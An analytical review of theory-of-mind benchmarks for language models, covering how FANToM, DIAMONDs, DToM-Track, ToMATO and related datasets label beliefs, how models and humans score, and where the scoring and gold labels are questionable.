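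A third possibility is that Collin isn't confused and the dialogue itself contains a mistake. InstructGPT wrote the dialogue, and the prompt that Kim and colleagues used to bring in a character said that the character "comes back after leaving the conversation". That may be why Nina announces that she is back. Elena was the one who had left, so InstructGPT may then have made Collin greet the wrong woman. A reader who treats the greeting as a mistake will agree with the gold label, while one who takes it literally will agree with the model. The access rule cannot distinguish these readings because it uses only the names attached to each line.

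A commenter on the post noted that FANToM's labels depend on who had access to the information, while the model seemed to be organizing the conversation around who was who. The commenter suggested that some apparent failures of belief tracking are disagreements about the participants, and that a benchmark may need to establish which account of them a model has adopted before testing whether it follows that account consistently. Frei agreed and proposed grading the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer.

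FANToM's other questions already allow a partial check. If a model's answers imply that Collin has mixed up the two women, it should still answer that Nina doesn't know about the tradition. Listing her among the people who know would confuse Collin's mistake with the facts. The all-correct score doesn't show this difference, because the whole set fails if only the disputed belief question is marked wrong.

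### How far behind people are they?

GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, 20 points below the students' 87.5% (28 of 32 sets). The 95% interval is roughly 72% to 95% for the students and about 60% to 74% for GPT-5.5, using either of its possible sample sizes. Combining the two gives a gap of between 3 and 31 points, so the difference could be small or very large.

Even that range is too narrow, because it treats every set as independent. FANToM has nearly three factual questions per conversation, so a model that misreads one conversation can fail several sets. Eleven students shared 32 sets, or about three each, and one careless volunteer could have lowered the human score by nine points. Kim and colleagues also gave each set to only one person. Without a second reader, the results don't show whether the four failures came from students' slips or from gold labels like the one about Collin. No one tested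 people on the particular sets in Frei's sample.

The students also had fewer questions to get right. They answered three per set, while a model has to answer about twelve for a set with four characters, counting the yes/no questions and usually a second belief question. Suppose a person and a model each answer 97% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The person will get all three answers right in 91% of sets, and the model will get all twelve right in 69%. The number of questions alone could therefore produce a gap about as big as the one between the students and GPT-5.5.

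Real mistakes cluster, since a model that wrongly puts Nathaniel on a list will probably also say "yes" when asked about him directly. The extra questions therefore lower a model's score less than this example implies. Frei also found that the models did clearly worse than people on the answerability and information access questions themselves, so the number of questions probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Scoring the models on only the three formats that the students answered would be a better test, and it wouldn't require any new answers.

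Some later work misreports what the students' score measures. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), which reports 80.0% on FANToM for GPT-4o with symbolic help, describes 87.5% as the students' average per question and says they did noticeably worse on the all-correct score. In the original results, 87.5% is the all-correct score, and the average over the three question types is 91.7%.

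### Scores for newer models

Few published FANToM results cover models newer than Frei's. Chung and colleagues tested two, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and a July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 1,805 two-option questions and scored each one separately, so their percentages cannot be compared with 67.4%.

GPT-5.6 Luna got 72.2% of these questions right, but only 24.2% of the ones about beliefs. Guessing would have given about 50%. The overall score is much higher because 1,446 of the questions ask who knows something and only 227 ask what somebody believes. Luna scored 97.7% on FANToM's control questions. On the belief questions, it seems to have assumed that characters knew what was said while they were absent.

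This is surprising, given that Frei's models did best on two-choice belief questions. Lei and colleagues also got far higher scores from GPT-5.4, which is older than Luna. With chain of thought, it answered 88.0% of 324 belief questions correctly, not far below the students' 93.8%. Symbolic help raised the model's score to 97.5%. GPT-5.4 did about equally well on first- and second-order questions. The three other models in that study, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, did better on the second-order ones, as most models had in 2023.

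Luna most likely scored low because Chung and colleagues ran it at low reasoning effort and told it to return only the letter of an option. They ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning switched off, and it got 39.6% of the belief questions right.

*PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) shows how much such settings can matter, although it tested only older models. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 10.8% of FANToM's false-belief questions right when it had to pick an answer without giving reasons, and 49.1% when it could reason step by step first. Luna may be weaker than GPT-5.4 regardless of settings, but a fair comparison would require running both models with the same prompt and the same amount of reasoning.

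Jev, a model built to choose among given options and assign a probability to each, had the highest FANToM score in Chung and colleagues' tests, 79.6%. It got 73.1% of the belief questions right, three times Luna's score, but only 72.0% of the control questions. Jev avoids Luna's error of treating everyone as knowing everything, but it often answers that people don't know things they do know.

| Test | Model and setting | What has to be right | Score (%) |
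|---|---|---|---|
| Frei | GPT-5.5 | Every answer in a question set | 67.4 |
| Lei and colleagues | GPT-5.4, chain of thought | One belief question | 88.0 |
| Chung and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | One question of any type | 72.2 |
| Chung and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | One belief question | 24.2 |
| Chung and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | One question of any type | 61.8 |
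| Jeon and Lee | GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain of thought | One belief question | 59.0 |

Jeon and Lee label their last column of results "All", the name Kim and colleagues use for the all-correct score. Jeon and Lee's "All" is the average over all the belief questions, and a high average is much easier to get than a high all-correct score.

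## Separating hearing, state tracking and belief inference in FANToM

A score doesn't show where a model went wrong. Suppose a model answers that Kailey knows Linda has a golden retriever, when Kailey had gone for coffee before the dog was mentioned. The model may have missed her leaving, which is a mistake in parsing (turning the conversation into a list of who arrived, who left and who said what). It may have registered that she left but not that she missed the remark about the dog, which is a mistake in state tracking (here, keeping a record of what each person has heard). Or it may have had the record right and still drawn the wrong conclusion about what Kailey thinks, which is a mistake in belief inference.

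Two projects have tried to tell these mistakes apart by doing part of the task for the model and measuring how much its answers improve. Their conclusions seem to conflict. Jung and colleagues (2024) found that models could tell who had heard what but failed to infer beliefs from this. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) concludes that models fail mainly at parsing and state tracking, and that little of the difficulty lies in inferring beliefs.

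### Who heard each line

Jung and colleagues took stories from ToMi and the short conversations from FANToM, and labelled every sentence or utterance with the characters who perceived it. For ToMi, they used 600 story-question pairs and got the labels from SymbolicToM, an existing program that keeps a graph of the story's world. They checked 50 of its outputs, found two kinds of mistake and corrected both throughout. In one, the program labelled everybody in the room as perceiving a sentence like "Olivia loves the skirt", although Olivia hadn't told anyone.

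For FANToM, one of the researchers marked by hand when each character joined and left, and a program then listed who heard each utterance in between. A character counts as joining when they first speak, because nobody can tell how long they had been listening before that. They count as leaving after the last farewell, and as hearing all of that utterance even if the speaker turns to somebody else halfway through. Two of the researchers compared their labels on 20 samples and found no disagreement, which is expected with such mechanical rules.

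They then ran two tests on eight models from 2023 and 2024. In the first, the prompt spelled out the access rule and the model had to list the audience of every utterance. In the second, the model received the correct audience next to each utterance and answered FANToM's usual questions. If models failed FANToM because they lost track of who was there, these labels should have helped a lot.

The labels barely helped. On average, the models correctly identified the audience for 92.6% of FANToM's utterances, but when someone had missed the information, their all-correct scores stayed close to zero with or without the labels.

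Jung and colleagues next built a procedure called PercepToM. The model first lists who heard each utterance. A program then uses these labels to delete every utterance that the character in question didn't hear, and the model answers from what is left. The researchers also ran a version in which the program used the correct labels instead of the model's. The table gives results for question sets in which somebody lacked the information. The first column counts utterances, and the others are all-correct scores.

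| Model (%) | Audience right | Conversation only | Correct labels added | Unheard lines deleted, model's labels | Unheard lines deleted, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.7 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 30.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 89.2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

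Deleting the lines helped GPT-4o far more than chain of thought, which got it to 24.1%. Replacing GPT-4o's own labels of who had heard what with the correct ones added only half a point, so its labels were already good enough. Jung and colleagues conclude that models lack what psychologists call inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information. In children, this ability develops closely with theory of mind.

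### How bad was the step from hearing to belief?

The first two columns of scores exaggerate the contrast because they use different units. Hearing is scored per utterance, whereas a model must answer every question in a set correctly to get credit for the set. These conversations average about 23 utterances, so GPT-4o's 97.7% means it mislabelled the audience of roughly one utterance in every two conversations. If its mistakes fell at random, it would have labelled every utterance correctly in about 58% of conversations. That is still far above 1.7%, and supplying the correct labels would have fixed the mistakes anyway.

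Jung and colleagues also compared scores across models. Accuracy on audiences didn't reliably predict belief scores, but belief scores with labels supplied did correlate with those without. Neither result is strong evidence, because there were only eight models and their scores varied little. Most were very good at identifying audiences, and nearly all scored close to zero on beliefs. The second comparison also used the same questions on both sides, as Jung and colleagues point out.

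The deletion result is more informative, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o can infer beliefs once it has the right lines. With the mention of the golden retriever deleted, GPT-4o knows as little about the dog as Kailey does. It can answer that the transcript doesn't give a breed, without considering what Kailey knows. FANToM was designed so that the model knows more than the character, and the deletion removes that difference.

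Poor inhibitory control does not explain every model's failure either. Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral still failed more than 93% of sets after the program removed the lines they were supposedly unable to ignore. Something else must have caused these failures, perhaps the number of answers each set requires.

GPT-4o also did badly on question sets where everybody ended up with the information, getting all answers right in 7.7% of sets with the plain conversation and 10.2% when unheard lines were deleted using correct labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the reverse pattern. Given the labels, it got 50.5% of these sets right but none of the sets in which somebody lacked the information, as one would expect from a model that answers as if everybody knows everything. After the deletions, GPT-4o may have made the opposite error, answering too often that somebody lacked the information.

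Later work supports the general idea that models benefit from working out explicitly who perceived what. *EnigmaToM* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that maps where each event took place and hides the events a character could not observe. For a second-order question, it hides what either person missed. This gives the right answer in the office case. With the conversations that Chloe and Ana each missed hidden, the only time left is two o'clock, which is when Ana thinks Chloe expects to meet. Switching the hiding off lowered accuracy on FANToM by an average of 10.3 percentage points across models.

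A second system, from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), goes through a text step by step and keeps four guesses, written in ordinary sentences, about what a character is thinking. It gives more weight to the guesses that best explain what the character does next. Before guessing, the model works out what the character perceived. Removing this perception step lowered GPT-4o's all-correct score on FANToM by 17.0 points, while weighting all four guesses equally did not lower it.

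The size of PercepToM's benefit is less certain. Xu and colleagues wrote their own version because the original code wasn't available, and it raised GPT-4o's score only from 47.6% to 52.1%. Their figures average over individual questions and don't separate the sets in which somebody lacked the information, so the gain isn't directly comparable with the one in the table. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, the procedure slightly lowered the score.

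### PDDL-Mind: a program keeps the record

PDDL-Mind, the system in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, gives the program more of the work. PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is a notation from 1998 for automated planning. It describes each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and its effects, which hold afterwards. A file of such descriptions is called a domain. The researchers wrote one domain for all their benchmarks, and the system then calls a language model three times:

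1. The model lists the people and things involved and describes the starting situation. It treats a conversation as a place, and everyone taking part is "at" that place.
2. The model translates the text into a sequence of formal actions, such as Linda telling the others something.
3. The model receives a step-by-step record of what each person has seen and heard, and answers the question.

Between the second and third calls, an ordinary program executes the actions one at a time, rejects any whose preconditions don't hold and writes the record. For conversations the rule that matters most is the one for hearing. If a is a person, l a place and u an utterance, it amounts to this:

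at(a, l) → heard(a, u)

When Linda describes her dog, a golden retriever, Kailey is absent, so the list of things Kailey has heard doesn't include it. The domain also has terms for what people have said, seen and picked up, but none for what they believe.

With chain of thought alone, GPT-4o averaged about 45% on FANToM and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 40.5%. With PDDL-Mind, GPT-4o reached 80.0%. Its score fell to 74.7% when the researchers removed the program's verification, and to 69.7% when they removed the ready-made domain, so that the model had to infer what each kind of event changes.

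From results like these on three benchmarks, the paper attributes a large share of the gap between models and people to parsing, most of the rest to verified state tracking, and the small remainder to belief inference. The claim about state tracking doesn't fit FANToM. After parsing, GPT-4o was 12.8 points short of the human score that the paper uses, and verification closed 5.3 of those points, less than half.

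Verification may have done so little there because telling somebody something has no preconditions for the program to check. In a story about a kitchen, the program can reject an attempt to open a cupboard in another room. In a conversation, it has no basis for rejecting an utterance, so it mainly writes out who heard what.

The 5.3-point difference may also be partly chance. The researchers sampled 50 examples per sub-category, and all three scores are consistent with a total of 300 questions. A sample of that size can produce a five-point difference by chance, though the ten-point difference between 69.7% and 80.0% is probably real.

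### The scores around the 80%

The paper's table comparing several models gives GPT-4o's score with the full system as 78.5% instead of 80.0%. This makes little difference to the argument, but the choice of human score matters more. The paper uses 87.5%, the students' all-correct score, instead of 91.7%, their per-question average. Measured against the average, GPT-4o with PDDL-Mind is about 12 or 13 points behind people, not the 7.5 or 9 that the paper's figures imply. It has still closed roughly three quarters of the gap between 45% and the human average.

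The starting point of 45% is harder to accept. It matches the 45.3% that Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o with chain of thought. But *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o with chain of thought got 40.7% of whole question sets right on 64 of FANToM's conversations. It answered every answerability question correctly in 53.7% of sets and every information access question correctly in 71.2%. Its average over the three question types therefore can't have been much below 55%, and was probably well above it. On that baseline, PDDL-Mind would add at most about 25 points rather than 35.

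Claude Sonnet 4.5's result of 40.5% is also suspicious, since Claude is newer and generally stronger than GPT-4o. One possible cause is the answer format. In the experiments on thought-tracing, the system that keeps four guesses, reasoning models received extra formatting instructions because they scored much lower without them. If Claude had a similar problem here, some of its apparent state-tracking errors are formatting errors.

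*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* has a related fault in its comparison with rival systems, which mixes two metrics. It lists EnigmaToM at 55.3% and thought-tracing at 54.7%, which makes them look about equally good, but EnigmaToM's figure is an average over questions and thought-tracing's is an all-correct score. Thought-tracing's average must be higher than 54.7%, so PDDL-Mind's lead over it is smaller than the table suggests.

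### Where does belief inference begin?

Much of the disagreement between the two projects is about how to classify one step. Once a model has the audience of each utterance, it still has to select the utterances Kailey heard. Jung and colleagues count this selection as part of getting from perception to belief, while PDDL-Mind treats it as state tracking and has a program do it. Both projects found that GPT-4o improved greatly when a program did the selection.

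They also seem to disagree about parsing, since Jung and colleagues found models good at identifying audiences, while most of PDDL-Mind's gain on FANToM appeared before verification. But in PDDL-Mind the language model does the parsing itself, in the first two calls. GPT-4o could evidently write down who was there and who said what when asked to, but it didn't reliably do this unprompted and then use the result. Its answers don't show whether it never worked out who was present or worked it out and ignored it. Settling that would take evidence from inside the model.

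Newer models seem to have less need for a program to keep records for them. GPT-5.5 got an all-correct score above 67% without one, and in the tests by Lei and colleagues, symbolic help raised GPT-5.4's score on belief questions by less than ten points.

The more serious problem is that PDDL-Mind's rule for hearing is almost the same as the access rule that produced FANToM's gold labels. A program that applies the rule to a correctly parsed conversation will reproduce most of the labels, and the model then only has to look them up. The researchers excluded the examples they had used to design the domain from the test, which prevents answers from leaking into the system but doesn't remove the rule. They acknowledge that their gains may reflect a match with the predefined domain rather than a general improvement in theory of mind.

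GPT-4o still scored 69.7% without the ready-made domain, which counts in PDDL-Mind's favor. But "people hear what is said while they are there" is an obvious rule, and a model asked to write its own would probably write a similar one.

The 80% result suggests that FANToM requires little belief inference beyond working out who heard what, which fits the paper's broader argument about similar benchmarks. It doesn't show that GPT-4o is good at inferring beliefs, because FANToM hardly tests that. In the case of Chloe and her phone, PDDL-Mind would make the same mistake as the access rule. A harder test would have two people hear the same words and form different beliefs.

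The researchers also did not break down GPT-4o's remaining errors on FANToM. They sorted errors by hand only for the other two benchmarks, MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. In one example from MMToM-QA, which is about people searching a home for objects, the model recorded a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of a container. Opening it then broke a rule, and the program dropped the rest of the record without warning. Missing Kailey's return in FANToM could do similar damage, since she would be recorded as absent for everything said afterwards.

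In the other example, the record was correct. Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and closes the door, and the model concludes that she was looking for chips. This is a mistake about what Karen wants, not what she believes, so we can learn little about FANToM from this example. The remaining fifth of answers on FANToM could contain any of the three kinds of mistake, along with some doubtful labels, such as the one about Gina and Anna's workouts.

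## Beliefs that change during a conversation: DIAMONDs and DToM-Track

FANToM mostly tests whether a model can identify when someone lacks a piece of information. Kailey misses the talk about the dog, so she doesn't know its breed. Chloe, by contrast, has a belief about the meeting time after her call, but it is out of date. To say what Chloe believes, a model has to keep track of both times and work out which one she has.

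Two newer benchmarks test whether models can track beliefs that change during a conversation. In DIAMONDs, numbers change while someone is out of the room. The questions in DToM-Track are about what a speaker believed before and after changing their mind, and nobody leaves the conversation.

### A budget that keeps changing

*DIAMONDs* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2025) has 3,786 questions about 584 generated conversations. Each conversation has four to seven speakers, who discuss things like budgets and sales forecasts. To answer each question, a model has to calculate a quantity from figures scattered through the conversation.

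When Ghosh and colleagues simply asked language models to write such conversations, the figures contradicted each other and the absences went wrong. They therefore split the job into steps:

1. A language model writes a word problem with figures for each participant, and a question about the result.
2. It writes one change for each participant, such as needing two more motors. No change may depend on another.
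3. A random process decides who leaves, who comes back and when each change comes up. The pieces are then put together as a script.
4. Two language models solve the problem from the script separately. If they disagree, both see the two solutions and try again, and the script goes in the bin if they still disagree.
5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the script into dialogue, with instructions not to bring returning participants up to date.

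Since the changes are independent, the gold label for a total under the access rule is the original total plus every change that the person was there to hear.

In one conversation, Alex, Bella, Chen and Diana are planning science fair projects, and the question is how much money all four projects need. Everybody hears the original figures, which add up to $1,015, before people start coming and going.

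| Change | Effect on the total | Who hears it |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wants 5 more handouts | +$10 | Alex, Bella, Diana |
| Chen needs 2 more motors | +$40 | Alex, Bella, Chen |
| Bella needs another safety set | +$30 | Alex, Bella, Chen |
| Diana drops 2 posters | −$10 | Alex, Bella, Diana |

The final total is $1,085. Diana misses the two big increases, and the two changes she hears cancel out, so she still thinks the total is $1,015. Chen also misses two changes, but the ones he misses cancel out, so he arrives at the correct $1,085 by luck.

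This makes the item a weak test of belief tracking. A model that ignores absences and answers $1,085 for everybody is right about three of the four people, and one that ignores every change is right about Diana. To allow for rounding, Ghosh and colleagues also accept any answer within 2% of the correct one, or about $21 here. A model could therefore overlook Alex's handouts and still get full credit.

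It is also a stretch to say that Diana *believes* the total is $1,015. Nobody in the conversation adds up the budget, so the label is the figure she would get if she worked it out from what she had heard. A real person returning from a long absence might well suspect that the others had changed something and ask them first.

### How much of the error is arithmetic?

Some questions ask for the answer given the whole conversation, and others ask for it from one participant's perspective. Ghosh and colleagues divided the second kind by whether the participant had all the relevant information or had missed an update. They tested five models from 2024, all of which reasoned step by step and had several rounds to revise their answers.

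| Correct answers (%) | Whole conversation | Participant with full information | Participant with outdated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 78.4 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | 54.8 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.2 | 51.6 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 50.0 | 31.2 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11.5 | 10.5 | 8.6 |

The whole-conversation questions serve as a control because they require the same kind of arithmetic without tracking anyone's perspective. Claude got 80% of them right. Questions about a participant with outdated information involve fewer changes, so the arithmetic is no harder, but Claude's score fell to 28.1%. Most of that drop must come from using figures the person never heard or leaving out figures they did hear.

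Dividing the last column by the first roughly corrects for arithmetic errors, assuming these are equally common on both kinds of question and unrelated to mistakes about who heard what. By this estimate, Claude used the right figures in about 35% of the outdated cases, GPT-4o in 28%, Llama 405B in 31% and Llama 90B in 32%. So the four larger models may have been about equally good at tracking who knew what, and Claude's lead over Llama 90B on these questions would then come mostly from better arithmetic. The smallest model failed so many of the ordinary problems that we can't use its scores to judge belief tracking.

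As with FANToM's question sets, errors add up. A model that was right about each of four changes 77% of the time would get all four right only 35% of the time.

GPT-4o lost 19 points on participants who had full information. Arithmetic can't explain the drop, because the correct answer for these participants is the same as for the whole conversation. GPT-4o may have overcorrected, assuming that people had missed things they had heard. Newer models sometimes made the same mistake on FANToM when they left people like Cash off the list.

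Even the whole-conversation errors probably come less from calculating than from finding the figures. Ghosh and colleagues built the dataset with Claude and GPT-4o, and it contains only problems that two models agreed on when they read the script. Adding irrelevant figures, such as the floor area of Chen's workshop, lowered GPT-4o's score on these questions from 73.8% to 65.4%, but lowered Claude's by only about a point. Some of the gold labels are also wrong. Five graduate students checked a sample of 66 items and judged about 91% of them valid.

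There is no human baseline, which is a bigger gap here than it would be for FANToM. The science fair conversation alone has four budgets, fourteen kinds of purchase and three absences, and many people would lose track of them without taking notes. A rerun on current models would also be useful. They should make far fewer mistakes in simple arithmetic, so their remaining errors would be better evidence about belief tracking.

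### What did Alex believe before turn four?

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) introduces DToM-Track, which has 5,794 four-option multiple-choice questions. Its conversations have only two speakers each, so it doesn't test groups.

In the main example, a customer called Alex wants to book a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes the restaurant takes same-day bookings. At turn four, Alex learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. The benchmark's questions cover what Alex believed before the change, what Alex believes after it and when the belief changed.

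Llama 3 70B plays both speakers. A plan written in advance specifies who will change their mind, at which turn, and what their old and new beliefs are. Before each line, the model writes a thought that the other speaker can't see. At the planned turn, the model must put the new belief in the thought and mark the change in the spoken line with a phrase like "Actually" or "I just realized".

| Correct answers (%) | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Ministral 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Average |
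|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the belief changed | 76.1 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 47.2 | 53.6 | 67.5 |
| Belief after the change | 71.3 | 65.7 | 68.5 | 64.9 | 57.9 | 55.0 | 63.9 |
| Belief at a given turn | 65.5 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 54.4 | 35.6 | 30.2 | 50.1 |
| Second-order belief | 62.0 | 49.2 | 57.9 | 43.4 | 37.0 | 34.0 | 47.2 |
| False belief | 59.2 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 42.0 | 35.6 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
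| Belief before the change | 40.9 | 40.0 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 12.1 | 15.6 | 27.7 |
| All questions | 63.3 | 56.1 | 55.1 | 51.1 | 37.6 | 35.7 | 49.8 |

Despite the labels, the questions also cover intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, and only a fifth of them are about beliefs in the narrow sense.

Every model did worst on questions about what the speaker thought before the change. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to human memory, in which recent information makes earlier information harder to recall. The problem persists in larger models, as they note, but the gap between "after" and "before" scores was smallest for Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 70B, at 26 and 30 points, and largest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 46.

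The two smallest Llama models scored well below the 25% expected from guessing. If a model had only lost the old belief, it would score near 25%. A model that scored 12% must have favored a particular wrong answer, most likely the new belief. This fits the idea that the update interferes with the older information.

The comparison with memory is limited, however, because the models had the whole conversation in their context. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined the internal states of eight language models after a user had changed a requirement in a dialogue. The old value could still be read with 87% to 90% accuracy at the point where it was first mentioned, and the new value could be read too. It was harder to read which of the two currently applied. The dialogues were about requirements, not beliefs, but the results suggest that models have trouble choosing between two available values rather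 than remembering the old one.

The wording of the questions may also be partly responsible. The example asks what Alex believed about reservations, but the templates have a slot only for the type of mental state, so they would produce something like "What was Alex's belief before the update at turn 4?" This doesn't specify which belief, and Alex had many before turn 4. The question also names the turn at which the new belief appears, which could lead a weak model to the wrong answer.

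Another possibility is that the old belief never came up in the spoken dialogue. If only the hidden thought recorded Alex's assumption that same-day booking was fine, a reader might have no way of knowing about it. The new belief is easier to find, since the speaker was told to signal it out loud. The same signals probably help with the "when" questions, because a model can look for "Actually" without following anybody's beliefs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these phrases may act as cues and plan to test models without the phrases.

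### Language models check the questions

Nguyen and colleagues relied on automatic filters to remove bad items. A language model first looked for verbal signs of a change in each conversation and compared them with the plan. Other checks tested whether each question was clear and answerable from the conversation, whether the gold label was correct, and whether the wrong options were plausible but clearly wrong. Finally, they dropped items for which models failed to return a usable letter from A to D.

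The check on the planned changes is looser than it sounds. A conversation passes if the verifier finds every planned change and its F1 score is above 0.5. F1 here combines recall, the share of planned changes that the verifier found, with precision, the share of its findings that were planned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the plan has one belief change, and the verifier finds that change and an unplanned one. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.5, so F1 is 0.67 and the conversation is kept. If both changes are in Alex's beliefs, "When did Alex's belief change?" has two reasonable answers, but only one is marked correct.

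Nguyen and colleagues report no human check of the finished items and no human scores, so we can't tell from the 27.7% whether the "before" questions are hard for models in particular or are flawed. Having a few dozen people answer the 340 "before" questions would do much to settle this.

### Is a voiced thought a good gold label?

The hidden thoughts come from an earlier benchmark, *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025). It has about 5,400 questions on 753 conversations, again with two speakers, both played by Llama 3 70B. Each speaker has a goal and a personality that the other can't see. Before every line, the model must complete a thought that starts with words such as "I think" or "I think that he/she thinks". A program removes the thought before the other speaker gets the line, and the thought becomes the correct answer to a question about that moment. The three wrong options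 are other thoughts the same speaker had during the conversation.

This method can label cases that the access rule can't, such as when Alice is frustrated but Bob, who has heard every word she said, thinks she is relieved. FANToM does little to test this kind of misunderstanding, although it is probably more common in real life than missing a remark while out of the room.

There is a decent argument for trusting the thoughts. Alice is fictional, so her author decides what she thinks, and the author wrote the thought down just before writing her line. Human annotators of real conversations never see the speakers' thoughts. But a test subject sees only the dialogue, so the label is fair only if the dialogue supports it, and there are several reasons to doubt that it always does.

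Because the prompt requires a thought at every turn, a model told to continue "I think that she thinks" will write something even where a real person would have no opinion. The thoughts also needn't be consistent with each other, because in the formula that Shinoda and colleagues give, each new thought depends on the character's instructions and on what has been said aloud, but not on the character's earlier thoughts. People also often keep the same thought for a while. If Alice worries about money in her second line, she is probably still worried in her fifth, so an option marked wrong can be true of her at the moment in question.

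Some of the misunderstandings also look like careless writing. Shinoda and colleagues ran a version in which the speakers could see each other's thoughts, goals and personalities. Human judges still found a false belief in 30.5% of the cases they checked, compared with 51.0% when these were hidden. Information asymmetry can't explain why Bob misjudges Alice's feelings when he can read that she is frustrated.

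Shinoda and colleagues knew that raw thoughts would be unreliable labels, so they kept a question only if most of the crowd workers and GPT-4o mini considered its options correctly labelled. Seven turns per speaker in 753 conversations should give about 10,500 questions, so these checks seem to have removed around half.

The remaining questions are much better. People answered 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 77.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and 73.5% for GPT-4o mini. Choosing the option that shared the most words with the question gave 36.8%. Shinoda and colleagues point out that Llama may have outscored GPT-4o mini partly because a closely related model wrote the dialogues. The same caveat applies to Llama 3.3 70B in DToM-Track.

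The false-belief questions are less reliable. On false beliefs about intentions, people scored 78.1% and GPT-4o mini 47.4%, a clear gap even with only 32 questions in the human sample. On false beliefs about emotions, both scored about 72%. People's answers differed from the labels on more than a quarter of these emotion questions, so the model's errors on them are hard to interpret.

A voiced thought is reasonable evidence of a character's belief once people have confirmed that the dialogue supports it. People did confirm this for ToMATO. DToM-Track uses the same kind of thoughts with planned changes added, but only language models checked the result.

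### Following people from scene to scene

Beliefs also change between conversations. DynToM, from *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (2025), has 1,100 stories, each following two characters through five linked scenes, and 78,100 questions about how the characters' mental states develop. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) reported a score of 96.48% for a system that keeps a running record of each character's past and present mental states. That test used 1,420 questions, the number that 20 DynToM stories would provide.

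SocialMindChange extends this to groups of four. In *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, Liang and Nakamura (2026) had a language model plan how each character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions would develop over five scenes, then write dialogue to match. The plan supplies the gold labels. The questions ask what a helpful character should say next, or how a remark would change the others' states of mind. People got 76.6% right and GPT-4o 48.9%, falling to 37.5% with six characters. These figures should be treated with some caution, because the sample question has sixteen options while the published prompt calls for an answer of a, b, c or d. DeepSeek-V2 scored 4.2%, which is below chance for sixteen options, so at least some of the failures may come from the answer format. Many of the questions also depend on social judgement, such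 as which remark would calm a boy who has just failed a maths quiz, and a model could track his beliefs perfectly and still choose the wrong remark.

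## Common ground annotated in telephone calls: the CALLHOME corpus and Common-ToM

Language models wrote the conversations in FANToM, DIAMONDs and DToM-Track, so the characters have only the beliefs that the text, a plan or a hidden thought gives them. Real speakers also have beliefs they don't state, which annotators have to infer. In 2023, Markowska and colleagues annotated speakers' beliefs in four calls from CALLHOME, a collection of 120 unscripted telephone conversations in American English between close friends or relatives. Soubki and colleagues turned the annotations into the Common-ToM benchmark in 2024. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes Common-ToM as arguably the first theory-of-mind dataset built on natural spoken dialogue.

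Each call has only two speakers, and both are on the line throughout, so neither misses part of the conversation as Chloe did. Their knowledge differs because they lead separate lives, and each knows things the other hasn't heard yet. With no third person, the calls can't be used to test whether a model keeps the common ground of different pairs of people separate.

### Labelling what people say

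The annotators first split each utterance into propositions and replace the pronouns with what they refer to. When speaker A says, "I thought I was going to get to see everybody," the utterance yields three propositions: that A thought A was going to get to see everybody, that A was going to get to see everybody, and that A got to see everybody. The last is presumably false, so the annotators can't assume that a speaker believes every proposition in an utterance.

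A question gives one proposition for the act of asking and another for what the speaker asks about. If the other person just answers "no", the annotators write out the full denial as a new proposition. They then label each speaker's belief about every proposition, and its place in each speaker's common ground:

| | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Certain | The speaker is sure it is true |
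| | Possible | The speaker thinks it may be true |
| | Certainly not | The speaker is sure it is false |
| | None | The speaker expresses no belief about it |
| Common ground | Just added | Both speakers believe it mutually from this moment |
| | Already in | It was in the common ground before |
| | Rejected | One speaker brought it up and the other turned it down |

The scheme covers only what people say explicitly. Markowska and colleagues give the example of someone saying that England now has a king, Charles III. The annotators would record that Charles III is now king, but not the implication that the previous monarch wasn't a king. They would miss the key step in the office case for the same reason. When Chloe said she would bring the printouts at three, the meeting time became common ground between her and Ana, although Chloe never stated it.

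### "B is now not smoking"

Soubki and colleagues illustrate the labels with an excerpt from one call in which A asks about B's smoking. The proposition is "B is now not smoking", so the label "certainly not" means the speaker is sure B smokes.

| Turn | What happens | A's belief | B's belief | Common ground of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | B remarks that it's a small world | None | Certainly not | No label yet |
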